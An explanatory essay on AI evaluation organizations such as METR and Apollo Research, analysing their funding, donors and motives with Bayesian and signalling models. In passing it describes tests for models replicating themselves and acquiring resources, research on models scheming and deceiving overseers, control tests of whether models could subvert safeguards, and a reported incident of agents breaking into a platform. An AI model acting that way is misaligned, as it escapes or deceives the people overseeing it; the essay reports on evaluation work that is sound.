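# What Funding and Developer Payment Reveal About the Motives of AI Evaluation Organizations

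## Evaluation organizations, how they are paid, and two reasons to measure AI

An AI evaluation organization, or evaluator, is a body outside the AI companies that tests their models for dangerous abilities or reviews their safety claims. The models come from frontier developers, which are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the few other companies that train the most capable systems. The field of evaluators is small, but its influence has grown fast. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that there are a few dozen such organizations worldwide. In September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House document that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had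 started to give employee-like access to a team from the nonprofit METR.

AI evaluation organizations mostly measure danger and leave its removal to others. Someone who fears advanced AI could instead do alignment research, which tries to make a highly capable AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. An organization may choose measurement because it thinks alignment is so hard that the world first needs proof of danger. Or it may do so because money, access to models and demand for testing made measurement feasible for a small team. Outsiders cannot observe the founders' motives directly, but they can often find out who pays the organization and check the founders' own account against that.

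### Measuring a danger and removing it

In its early work, METR, which was called ARC Evals until December 2023, tested AI models for "autonomous replication", the ability to keep itself running on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. Researchers gave a model a task, such as installing the best available open-source language model on a server, and repeatedly prompted it for its next action. The model could run code on a remote server, control a browser and reason in text. The researchers carried out any action that was safe and legal and gave the model the result. They simulated the results of other actions. For example, when the model wrote an email to a stranger, a researcher received it and replied as the stranger. They then noted where the model got stuck, adjusted the prompts slightly and tried again. Even the most capable public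 models of the time failed at fairly basic steps. ARC Evals warned against relying too heavily on this result because it had not yet fine-tuned the models (trained them further) to correct their weaknesses.

Much of the work is choosing the task. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, described the procedure in an interview with Daniel Filan, published as *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024). Her team starts from a threat model, a story of how something very bad might happen. It works out what an AI would have to do in that story, turns those activities into tasks that a computer can run repeatedly, and then looks for shorter and cheaper tasks that still predict performance on the expensive ones. Each step away from the original story makes the tasks less realistic. For instance, the team can't let a model commit real crimes, so it has to find a harmless substitute.

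When a model fails a task, the result supports what ARC Evals called a safety argument, a simple, empirically checkable case that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If a model cannot keep itself running and copy itself, it matters much less whether it is aligned. Once a model can do these things, the argument no longer holds and someone has to make a different one, for instance that tight security confines the model or that the model is demonstrably aligned. Capability testing can show how long people can manage without an aligned model, but it cannot produce one.

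Some evaluation work is closer to alignment research than this. Apollo Research, a London organization, tests whether models deceive their overseers, which depends on what a model is inclined to do as well as what it can do. In its founding announcement, Apollo wrote that its approach alone could not yield safe AI and that others still had to solve the technical alignment problem. It argued that if researchers can detect deception, they can try one alignment method, watch it fail in relative safety and try another. Otherwise, they may get only one try at aligning a very powerful model. Apollo has since worked on alignment as well. *About Apollo* says that in 2025 it worked with OpenAI on interventions meant to reduce deceptive behaviour.

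### Who does the testing

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began in 2022, when Barnes left OpenAI and started ARC Evals inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The centre's head, Paul Christiano, advised the project, though it ran largely apart from the centre's other work. According to its *Updates*, METR announced its split from the centre on 19 September 2023 and its new name on 4 December. METR still tests models before their public release (pre-deployment evaluation), including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026. It also studies the developers themselves. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal evidence of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research.

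Apollo Research announced itself on 29 May 2023, according to its *Our blog* page. It studies scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release and published what it describes as the first evidence that frontier models can scheme when their situation gives them a reason to.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, which set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and later renamed it. The remaining organizations are commercial testers. Irregular, a security company, tests models for hacking ability. Vals AI, a for-profit startup that measures how models perform on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Accenture, the consulting firm, entered the field through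 its AI business Faculty, whose employees are to work inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders with lasting access to a developer's systems and staff, close to that of an employee.

### Donations, unpaid testing, fees and government money

METR and Apollo Research both started with donations. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended $1,535,480 for Apollo's start-up costs, and Apollo still relied primarily on philanthropy before it became a company in 2026. Donors give such money for a broad purpose, not usually to buy a particular test of a particular model.

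In unpaid testing, an evaluator examines a developer's model or safety claims without charging the developer. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, while companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (the units in which developers meter the use of a model). This in-kind support saves an evaluator the cost of running the models but does not cover salaries. CNBC reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a contractor investigated, and METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

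Someone still paid those employees, because unpaid testing always depends on income from elsewhere. METR's income comes chiefly from donors. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR said that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, and it presented risk assessment as a new line of work. A reader who learns that an evaluator works unpaid still doesn't know who funds it.

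Developer fees are the ordinary commercial arrangement: the company being evaluated pays the evaluator. Anthropic funds Accenture's embedded work directly. It justified this by citing the urgency of the task, and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Investment belongs in or near this category because investors expect customers to repay them, though those customers need not be frontier developers. Apollo Research (2026) raised a first round of investment to build tools that monitor AI coding agents, and it hopes eventually to sell them to a broader market.

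Government money comes in several forms. The British state runs the AI Security Institute as a public body. It also appears among the supporters that METR thanks on its website, alongside foundations and individual donors. METR reports that a small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI. METR therefore relies on donations, tests without charge, uses free tokens and holds a government contract, all in the same year.

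### Difficulty-driven and opportunity-driven

The two motives are easiest to define by what would make an organization change its evaluation strategy. The strategy is difficulty-driven if the organization would change it after coming to believe that alignment is easier or harder than it had thought, even if its funding and access stayed the same. The strategy is opportunity-driven if the organization would change it in response to a change in funding, access or demand, even if its beliefs about alignment stayed the same.

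An organization is opportunity-driven, in the useful sense, if it changes direction when funding does. For example, its staff would move to alignment research if donors lost interest in testing and offered them the same sum for that instead. Stopping when the money runs out is not enough to qualify, since any organization does that. A strategy can also respond to both kinds of change, and most real ones probably do to some degree, but the table shows only the pure cases.

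| | Would change course if its view of alignment changed (difficulty-driven) | Would change course if money, access or demand changed (opportunity-driven) |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinks alignment is hard** | Expects dangerous systems before anyone can align them, and measures so that the world has proof in time. Would turn to alignment research if a solution came to look near. | Shares the fear, but measures because developers would lend models, donors would pay and a small team could do the work. Would move to other safety work if those conditions moved. |
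| **Thinks alignment is manageable** | Expects developers to repair the faults that tests reveal, and measures to find them. Would call for a halt if repairs came to look hopeless. | Tests models as ordinary quality control because customers ask for it. Would test something else if they stopped asking. |

People tend to overlook the top right cell. It would include researchers who are convinced that alignment is very hard, have no promising idea for solving it, and take up measurement because developers offer them models to test and a foundation offers them salaries. With different offers, they would have taken up something else. This is not dishonest, and most donors would want them to put their effort where it can have an effect, so "opportunity-driven" is not an accusation. METR's 2025 progress report uses a similar word for some of its own work, listing "high-priority opportunistic projects",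 with advice to companies on their safety policies as the example.

A sincere statement of fear therefore does little to show which motive an organization has, because organizations in both cells of the top row would make one. Outsiders cannot rerun history with different donors, but they can look for choices that one motive makes more probable than the other. The likelihood ratio expresses this comparison as a number.

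### What METR and Apollo said about their reasons

ARC Evals thought it "very plausible" that AI systems would end up misaligned, with goals at odds with a thriving civilization. It thought this was more likely to happen despite safety efforts than through malice, and saw reason to expect superficial attempts at alignment to produce flattering or deceptive behaviour. It considered a wait-and-see approach inadequate because events could move quickly, and it did not want the developer alone to decide whether to release a risky model. It declined to argue for faster or slower progress. It also hoped that safety standards tied to its tests would increase the incentives for alignment research.

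That puts ARC Evals in the top row of the table, but its column is harder to determine. Barnes told TIME magazine that she left OpenAI partly because she felt a neutral third party should be developing evaluations, and partly because, as one of the company's more openly critical employees, she expected to be more effective outside. These reasons concern who should do the measuring. In TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she also explained why METR tests for autonomy: it takes less specialized expertise than, say, biosecurity testing, and an AI that acts fully independently might be impossible to switch off. Her answer includes both feasibility and fear, but it explains why METR chose to measure that danger, not why it measures at all.

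Barnes told Filan that METR's mission was for the world to "not be taken by surprise by dangerous AI stuff happening". METR would run whichever evaluation mattered most to the argument that a system is safe. For the models of 2024, that meant capability tests. Later it might mean tests of alignment, or of control, which is whether safeguards would hold even if the model tried to subvert them. On this account, METR's strategy depends on what the models can do, which neither definition mentions.

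METR came closest to answering the counterfactual question when it explained that it had never claimed to be an auditor. It wrote that its top priority was the science of evaluations. Whether it would expand into testing models for companies depended on, among other things, whether governments required access, whether developers were keen to work with it, and whether it could hire the people without hurting the scientific work. It did not list the difficulty of alignment as a factor. METR thus openly described a plan to offer testing if the opportunity arose, while attaching no such conditions to the science.

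By 2026 METR had reworded its mission. EA Forum's *METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)* gives the older version, which was to build the science of assessing risks accurately, so that humanity is informed before it develops transformative AI. METR now aims to find and publish evidence of what advanced systems can do, what dangers follow from that and how well safeguards work, "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". It says that it studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It still warns about superficial alignment in nearly the same words. METR's stated belief about alignment has barely changed, while its work has expanded from replication tests to investigations inside companies. Wider access could explain that expansion, as could more capable models, as Barnes had predicted, and the mission statement is consistent with both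 explanations.

Apollo Research gave a narrower reason in 2023. It said that deception is a crucial step in many catastrophic scenarios and called detecting it "the most important and tractable step" towards dealing with the problem. It also argued that demonstrations of deception would help shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that their models are safe, as makers of medicines and aircraft do. Apollo promised that if its best tools proved inadequate, it would say so publicly and argue against building potentially dangerous models. Its eight founding researchers and engineers had strong backgrounds in alignment research, so a lack of skill in that field does not explain why they chose evaluation.

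The announcement was also an appeal for donations, with a stated funding gap of $1.4 million for the first year. Donors who fear misaligned AI would respond to these arguments, so founders with either motive would have had reason to make them. Apollo said in 2023 that its legal form would depend partly on how much philanthropy was available. In January 2026 it cited fast-growing market demand for its research and evaluations as a reason to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also binds it to a stated public purpose. That demand explains the new legal form and the monitoring product that came with it, but not why Apollo studies deception, which it had chosen to do more than two years earlier with the support of a philanthropic grant.

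## Stating what each motive predicts about funding

Founders with either motive could have made the statements that METR and Apollo Research made. A choice about money is better evidence if one motive makes it more probable than the other. But afterwards, almost any choice can look like support for the motive a reader already favours. An evaluator's refusal of money from developers, for example, can look like conviction to an admirer and good marketing to a cynic. To avoid this, one can estimate how probable each choice would be under each motive before checking what the organizations did.

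### Bayes' rule with two rival explanations

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. With two rival explanations, it is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability of one explanation divided by the probability of the other:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains that the likelihood ratio measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence than its rival does.

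Here is an example with invented numbers. A reader initially thinks an evaluator is twice as likely to be opportunity-driven as difficulty-driven, so the prior odds of its being difficulty-driven are 1 to 2. The evaluator then turns down a well-paid contract for checking whether shopping chatbots are polite. The reader had estimated that 60% of difficulty-driven evaluators would turn down such work, compared with 20% of opportunity-driven ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3 and the posterior odds are 3 to 2, which is a 60% probability that the evaluator is difficulty-driven. Counting gives the same answer, since 10 of every 30 evaluators would be difficulty-driven and 20 opportunity-driven. Six of the 10 and four of the 20 would turn down the contract, so six of the ten refusals would come from difficulty-driven evaluators.

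Suppose the evaluator publishes a warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic. If 95% of difficulty-driven evaluators and 90% of opportunity-driven ones would publish such a warning, the ratio is about 1.06 and the odds hardly change. An act that both kinds of organization are about equally likely to perform is little evidence of which kind performed it, even if the act is admirable.

Forensic scientists use the same reasoning in court, and the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), the official guidance for England and Wales, warns them about a common mistake. When a finding is three times as probable under one account of events as under the other, the mistake is to conclude that the first account is three times as likely to be true, or even that it is the more likely one. Which account is more likely, and by how much, also depends on all the other evidence.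 A reader who began with odds of 9 to 1 that the evaluator is opportunity-driven should still think so after the refused chatbot contract, though at reduced odds of 3 to 1.

Under the guidance, experts should assign probabilities to the possible findings before they examine anything. If the ratio would be close to 1 whatever they found, the method may be unable to settle the issue, and they should tell the people who instructed them. Experts without data may rely on their own judgement but must say so. Anyone who assigns such probabilities to AI evaluators is in that position, because the field is small and nobody has a list of the organizations' true motives to check estimates against.

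The guidance also calls for mutually exclusive propositions. The two motives do not quite meet that standard, because an organization can have both. A workable alternative is to compare an organization that responds mainly to its view of alignment with one that responds mainly to funding, access and demand.

Estimating these probabilities in advance also stops a reader from counting every outcome in favour of the same motive, because the probabilities of refusing and accepting must add up to 100% under each motive. If 60% of difficulty-driven evaluators and 30% of opportunity-driven ones would refuse developer fees, refusal is twice as likely among the difficulty-driven (a ratio of 2). Acceptance rates would then be 40% and 70%, a ratio of about 0.57. A reader who treats refusal as evidence that an evaluator is difficulty-driven must therefore treat acceptance as evidence against it.

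### When a choice separates two types

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when a choice can reveal something that outsiders can't observe. In his model, employers can't tell how productive applicants are before hiring them, but they can see how much education applicants have, which doesn't affect how well they do the job. One group of applicants is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. Education costs money and effort. For the less productive group, *y* units of education cost *y*, and for the more productive group they cost half that.

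Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units of education and 1 to everyone else. Applicants who skip education get 1. Those who meet the requirement are left with 2 − *y\** if they are less productive and 2 − *y\**/2 if they are more productive. The less productive therefore skip education if *y\** is above 1, and the more productive get it if *y\** is below 2, so any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the groups perfectly. At 1.5, for example, education would leave the less productive with 0.5 and the more productive with 1.25, compared with 1 without it.

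A choice thus separates two types only if it is worthwhile for one and not for the other. If education were equally burdensome for both groups, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. The separation also fails if the reward is so large that everyone gets educated.

Observers also learn nothing from a choice that everyone makes. If employers assume that people without a qualification are unproductive, and the qualification is easy enough to get, everyone gets it and employers never see evidence that could correct their belief. Similarly, if every donor and journalist treated developer fees as disqualifying, all kinds of evaluators would refuse them, and observers could no longer use a refusal to tell evaluators apart.

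Applicants in the model need not think of themselves as signalling. They only compare the return with the cost. Likewise, an evaluator may refuse fees without considering its audience and still reveal something about itself. Researchers have since applied the theory to organizations as well as people. The Nobel Prize page *A. Michael Spence* gives the example of firms that pay dividends to signal that they are profitable.

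### A model of refusing developer fees

Suppose a developer offers to pay an evaluator for its tests. Three amounts, all per year, determine the evaluator's answer:

- F is the fees that it gives up by refusing.
- R is the extra donations that refusal attracts.
- V is the value that the organization itself places on being independent, expressed in money.

The evaluator refuses the developer's money if R + V > F, where R is what donors would give if it refused, V is the value it places on independence, and F is the developer's offer. In another invented example, the developer offers $4 million, and independence is worth $5 million to a difficulty-driven evaluator and $2 million to an opportunity-driven one. The difficulty-driven evaluator refuses the offer even if donors would give nothing, but the opportunity-driven one refuses only if they would give more than $2 million.

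| | Refusal attracts $1M in donations | Refusal attracts $3M in donations |
|---|---|---|
| **Difficulty-driven (V = $5M)** | 1 + 5 = 6, more than 4: refuses | 3 + 5 = 8, more than 4: refuses |
| **Opportunity-driven (V = $2M)** | 1 + 2 = 3, less than 4: accepts | 3 + 2 = 5, more than 4: refuses |

If refusing the developer's money attracts $1 million in extra donations, only the organization that cares more about independence refuses, so an outsider can tell the two types apart. Above $2 million, refusing is profitable even for an organization that cares little about independence. At $3 million, for example, both types refuse and an outsider learns nothing. If the developer offered $8 million and refusal attracted $1 million, both types would accept, so acceptance would not distinguish them either.

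An outsider rarely knows R. Suppose a reader assigns probability *p* to R being $3 million and 1 − *p* to it being $1 million. The difficulty-driven evaluator refuses in either case, and the opportunity-driven one refuses with probability *p*, so a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1/*p* in favor of the difficulty motive. The ratio is 2 if *p* is 50%, but only about 1.1 if the reader is 90% sure that donors reward refusal generously. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the reader's beliefs about donors, which are unrelated to the evaluator's convictions.

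In practice R is unlikely to be zero. On the fundraising site Every.org, METR presents its independence as a reason to give, telling potential donors that relying on a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations independent and trustworthy. In the same appeal, METR rules out gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, which costs it some donations. Outsiders cannot know how much its donors would have given if METR had charged developers for its risk assessments.

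F also needs checking, because an evaluator that no developer has offered to pay gives up no income by announcing a strict policy against developer payment.

### Who values independence

The model assumes that independence is worth more to the difficulty-driven evaluator than to one that follows demand. The difficulty-driven evaluator measures AI so that the world has proof in time, so it must persuade people who distrust AI companies and who would discount a report that a company had paid for. An evaluator that follows demand has less need to persuade them if its customers are satisfied.

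But anyone who sells evaluations values credibility, because a developer has reason to pay for an outside evaluation if others trust it more than the developer's own word. If independence were worth $4 million to the opportunity-driven evaluator instead of $2 million, it would refuse the fees even with only $1 million in extra donations, and the separation would disappear. Spence limited his model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for reliable signals. Evaluators are few and can expect to deal with the same developers and donors again, so they all have reason to protect their reputations.

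A weaker form of the assumption still holds. A commercial evaluator values its credibility for the income it will bring later. If it permanently refuses developer fees, that income must come from governments, donors or other customers. A permanent refusal is therefore harder to explain by a commercial motive than a temporary one, or one that covers a single kind of work. V includes only the credibility that refusal adds, so it would be lower for both types if an evaluator could take fees and keep most of the public's trust, for instance by securing the right to publish whatever it finds.

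A more basic difficulty is that V depends on how much an organization fears misaligned AI, not on its motive for measuring. Frightened researchers who took up measurement because it was feasible would want believable proof just as much as those who chose it because of their view of alignment. Both groups might value independence at $5 million, and both would refuse the fees. A refusal can thus distinguish frightened evaluators from others, but it gives little evidence of whether an evaluator is difficulty-driven or opportunity-driven.

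The most useful observations come from periods when an organization's funding changed but its view of alignment did not, or the reverse. If donations collapse while its view stays the same, and it turns to whatever work still attracts money, that is evidence of an opportunity-driven strategy, although an organization close to bankruptcy may have no other choice. If its view shifts while its income holds steady, and its work changes too, that is evidence of a difficulty-driven strategy.

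### Predictions for four choices

The table gives the prediction for each motive and the arguments for the opposite prediction. An access window is the period in which a developer lets an evaluator test a model, together with the terms of that access.

| Choice | If difficulty-driven | If opportunity-driven | What reverses the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusing developer fees** | More likely, because proof of danger must convince people who distrust developers. | Less likely, because fees are income and a sign of demand. | Someone who thinks alignment is hard and time is short may take fees in order to grow. An opportunity-driven evaluator may refuse them because donors reward refusal. |
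| **Accepting short access windows** | Less likely, because a rushed test can miss a danger and reassure people falsely. | More likely, because access brings publicity and further invitations. | A brief look at an unreleased model may be better than none. A commercial tester may decline because a missed danger would ruin its name. |
| **Seeking government contracts** | Likely if the work could lead to required testing, even at low pay. | Likely if the contract pays well. | A fearful evaluator may take any well-paid contract to fund its unpaid work. A commercial one may advise at a loss because required testing would bring it customers. |
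| **Becoming a company** | Less likely, because investors expect a return and may push for products that sell. | More likely, as soon as customers offer more than donors. | Donations may be too small or too slow for someone who expects dangerous systems soon. An opportunity-driven evaluator may stay a nonprofit while donors are generous. |

Urgency accounts for several of these reversals. Two people can agree that alignment is very hard but disagree about how much time is left, and the one who expects dangerous systems within two years has more reason to accept money with conditions attached. For example, suppose 80% of difficulty-driven evaluators who think there is plenty of time would refuse fees, but only 30% of those who think time is short would. If the two groups are the same size, 55% of difficulty-driven evaluators would refuse. If 40% of opportunity-driven evaluators would also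 refuse, then refusal is about 1.4 times as likely among difficulty-driven evaluators. A reader who ignored urgency would use 80% instead of 55% and get a ratio of 2.

A real case supports the reversal for access windows. METR reported in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies to pilot informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures. It also thought it important for outside evaluators to have formal arrangements and access commitments, which it did not yet have. An evaluator might accept poor terms as a step towards better ones, or because it will take any access it can get, so what it does next is more informative than the acceptance. A difficulty-driven evaluator has a strong reason to publish how little time it had and what it could not test, since an unqualified result would mislead the people it wants to warn. An opportunity-driven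 evaluator has some reason to keep quiet about these limits if complaints might lose it the next invitation. But a careful commercial tester would also state them to protect itself from blame, so the ratio is probably only slightly above 1.

A government contract alone is the weakest of the four signs, because both motives predict it. But they predict that an organization will pursue different contracts. An organization that wants the world to have proof should prefer work that helps a government obtain access or write testing rules, even if another department pays more for something routine. An outsider could observe that preference only by knowing which contracts the organization passed over, and organizations seldom publish this.

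An organization that becomes a company reveals something about where it expects its money to come from, but its reason for measuring may not have changed. A better test of whether it is following demand is whether it drops research that its investors and customers do not want. A difficulty-driven company should continue some of that research at a cost to its profits, unless it has come to believe that its product does more for safety.

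### Whether the findings are reliable

Whether an organization's findings can be trusted is a separate question from why it measures. People often confuse the two, perhaps because developer fees raise suspicions about both. An evaluator that entered the field purely for the money may test carefully and report accurately, since its customers need reliable results. One that entered out of fear may be too ready to see danger in an ambiguous result, especially if its donors share the fear.

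Forensic laboratories can check an expert's reliability without knowing the expert's motives. The Forensic Science Regulator recommends proficiency tests in which the administrators know the range of acceptable answers and the expert does not, if possible without the expert knowing that it is a test. Where such tests are not available, laboratories can compare their results with one another's, and a colleague can review a case, preferably without knowing the first expert's opinion. A similar check for AI evaluators would be to give them a model deliberately trained to have a hidden dangerous behaviour and see whether they find it.

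Conflict-of-interest policies also concern reliability. METR says its highest priority is that its assessments of companies are accurate and impartial, and it commits to reducing conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing the rest. The policy gives readers some reason to trust METR's reports, but it is poor evidence of motive, because an opportunity-driven evaluator that sells credibility would want such a policy too.

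In the invented case with $3 million in extra donations, both types of evaluator refuse the fees, so the refusal doesn't show which motive an evaluator has. Yet both now work without the developer's money, which removes one source of pressure on their findings. A government official deciding whether to rely on a test report can therefore leave motive aside and assess the quality of the testing, but a donor who wants to know what the evaluator would do if the donations ended still needs to work out its motive.

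## Tracing philanthropic money to its source

Donations pay for most of METR's work, and they paid for most of Apollo Research's until it became a company. An evaluator funded by donations may still answer to its donors, who have opinions about AI and some of whom own stock in the companies being tested. To learn anything about motive from a donation, an outsider needs to know who gave it, how much they gave, where their wealth comes from, and whether the donor or the recipient chose the subject of the work.

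### How to follow a donation back

The named giver is usually easy to find, because evaluators thank supporters on their websites and large grantmakers publish the amount and purpose of each grant. But that giver is often an intermediary. A pooled fund collects money from many people, and its staff decide where to send it. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, began as the giving vehicle of a separate foundation, Good Ventures. An outsider therefore has to trace the money back through each intermediary to the person or company that supplied it. The tax returns that American private foundations must file each year help a little, since they list the foundations' grants and assets.

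The size of a donation means little without the evaluator's total income. A promised donation also differs from cash received, because the donor may spread it over several years or attach conditions to it.

The most important question about a donor's wealth is whether the donor still has a stake in a developer. Someone who sold all their stock ten years ago gains nothing from a favorable report. If the donor still has a stake, the share of the evaluator's income that depends on it can be found by multiplying the fractions at each step of the funding chain. In an invented example, 30% of an evaluator's income comes from a pooled fund, a foundation supplies 25% of the fund, and half of the foundation's assets are stock in one developer. Then 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.0375, so just under 4% of the evaluator's income traces back to that stock. The evaluator could truthfully say that it takes no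 money from the developer, even though a critic could correctly trace some of its income to the developer's stock.

The most direct evidence of an evaluator's motives is who chose the topic it studies. The evaluator decides how to spend an unrestricted gift, while the donor of a restricted gift has at least agreed to the topic and may have proposed it. Donors also have some influence through unrestricted gifts because they choose which organizations to fund, and outsiders rarely hear of evaluators whose plans no donor liked.

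### METR's donors

METR's first large donation, about $17 million, came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organization. METR announced it on 9 October of that year as funding for a project called Canary. On 14 August 2026, METR announced commitments of around $71 million made in the previous six months.

Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* annualizes the later figure to $142 million in commitments. That assumes the second half of the year brings in as much as the first, and it is not METR's yearly budget. Payroll gives a better sense of scale. Business Standard reported that METR had around 35 employees and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. If all 35 earned that maximum, salaries would total $17.6 million a year, and the $71 million would cover them for four years. METR has other costs and wants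 to hire more people, but it is no longer a small charity that depends on each new grant to keep operating.

METR names many of its supporters without giving amounts. Some have fortunes with no obvious link to a frontier developer. The Packard Foundation's money comes from Hewlett-Packard, The Pew Charitable Trusts' from oil, and Dylan Field co-founded the design company Figma. Others are closer to the companies that METR assesses:

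- Schmidt Sciences is the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy. His fortune comes largely from Google stock.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended grants to METR, mainly advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic.
- METR also thanks "individuals from Jane Street", a trading firm that bought Anthropic stock in 2024 from the bankrupt estate of the crypto exchange FTX. A trader's personal gift is not the firm's, though the trader's income depends on how well the firm does.

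So METR has supporters with links to at least two of the developers it assesses. Without amounts, outsiders can't do the multiplication above for any of them. The list is also incomplete, since it ends with "many others". METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) includes funding among the subjects that METR sorts into six levels of secrecy, from public to internally siloed.

Some evidence indicates who chooses the work. According to METR's *Why donate?*, gifts through the site Every.org reach it in batches and without restrictions, so those donors cannot pick a project. The Audacious Project's donors did back a named project, although in that programme organizations propose the ideas and donors choose among them. METR has published a list of what the $71 million will pay for, including studying autonomous capabilities, tracking AI systems that speed up AI research, and investigating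 incidents. The list doesn't show whether any donor asked for a particular item.

### The rule on gifts from developers' employees

METR used to have a much looser rule on gifts from AI company staff. Barnes wrote in an earlier fundraising post that METR was open to donations from individual employees of these companies, with constraints such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping the gifts below 50% of its funding. She gave this as an example of METR's "conflicting incentives". Such a rule would in principle let an evaluator get nearly half its funding from people who work for the companies it tests. The post mentions "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies, which suggests that she wrote it in 2025.

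METR now says that it "cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". It adopted this full ban after Barnes's post, and the ban was on its donation page by March 2026. That same month, METR described a narrower policy to the AI news site Transformer. According to *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, METR rules out money from AI companies, their executives, and people it works with directly on major risk management decisions. METR added that in practice it had generally applied much tighter restrictions and had turned down donations. Its formal policy may have lagged behind its practice, or it may have been rewriting the policy that month.

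The words "at the direction of" appear to cover donor-advised funds, which are accounts from which a charity makes grants that the donor recommends. It is less clear whether they cover pooled funds. METR thanks Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation, and Transformer expects both to receive donations from Anthropic employees. If an Anthropic engineer gives to a pooled fund and the fund's staff choose METR, the engineer hasn't directed the gift, but the money still came from Anthropic stock. The ban also doesn't mention former employees, some of whom could sell stock in Anthropic's buyback offer of February 2026.

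METR could be giving up a lot of money. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Transformer valued the pledges at $37.8 billion, using Forbes's estimate that each founder owned about 1.8% of the company, which was then worth $380 billion. By May 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. If the founders still owned the same share, their pledges would have been worth about $96 billion. A thousandth of that is $96 million, more than METR raised in its best six months.

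Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Commits 5% Of Its Shares For Public Benefit* reports that Anthropic matches its employees' equity donations and that around half of the staff take part. The company also plans to put 5% of its own shares into a fund that may give to nonprofits. Sophia and Sultan's *Anthropic, Musk outline dueling approaches to AI-era philanthropy* reports that this stake would be worth $75 billion to $100 billion at the valuations investors were considering for Anthropic's stock market listing. METR takes no money from AI companies, so it could not accept a grant from this fund.

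METR would have received only a small part of these sums, and more money might not have bought much more research. In the fundraising post, Barnes wrote that fundraising limited recruiting "to some degree". By 2026 she was telling Business Insider, as Business Standard reported, that METR's problem was finding talent rather than money. METR therefore seems to have tightened its rule around the time money was becoming less scarce. But the two constraints are partly linked, because METR competes for researchers with companies that pay extremely well, and with more money it could offer higher pay.

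Not every organization in METR's field follows the same rule. Transformer reports that Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies, and that three other safety nonprofits had no published policy on gifts from these companies' employees.

But developers, as well as other donors, can reward an evaluator for refusing the money. Anthropic's revised safety policy of February 2026 required that outside reviewers have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. An evaluator that had come to rely on gifts from Anthropic's employees might have lost its chance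 at the closest access any developer had offered. An opportunity-driven evaluator that wanted access would therefore have good reason to adopt the ban. This makes the ban decent evidence that METR values being believed, but weak evidence that concern about the difficulty of alignment motivates its work.

### When donors ask for evaluations

An evaluator that never sells anything can still be opportunity-driven, because a foundation that wants evaluations creates demand for them much as a customer does. People sometimes overlook this when they assume that only commercial income draws an organization away from its convictions.

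In early 2025, Open Philanthropy published a request for proposals on measuring AI capabilities. It expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million lasting six months to two years, and aimed to answer initial applications within two weeks. Universities, nonprofits, companies and people seeking money to found a new organization could apply. Open Philanthropy had published an earlier request in November 2023, for tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision).

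Open Philanthropy told applicants it was particularly interested in new tests of whether AI agents could automate AI research, master unfamiliar adversarial situations, undermine human oversight or carry out cyberattacks. Applicants could suggest another ability if they had a specific account of how it could lead to catastrophe. A team of capable engineers with no view on alignment could have picked an item from this list and built a respectable evaluation group around it.

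Applicants did not have to share Open Philanthropy's fears. Open Philanthropy argued that evaluations support "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to take specific precautions if its models reach a certain level of ability. People who expect fast progress can accept such a promise because they think it will take effect, and so can people who expect slow progress, because they doubt it ever will. This makes evaluation easier to fund than work that only one side thinks necessary, but a grant for evaluation therefore reveals little about the recipient's beliefs.

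These calls cannot explain why METR and Apollo started, because METR began in 2022 and Apollo announced itself in May 2023, before either call. Open Philanthropy also cited work by both organizations as useful examples in the 2025 call, so the evaluators had some influence on the funder. An organization founded after the calls to work on one of the listed subjects could have been started because funding was available.

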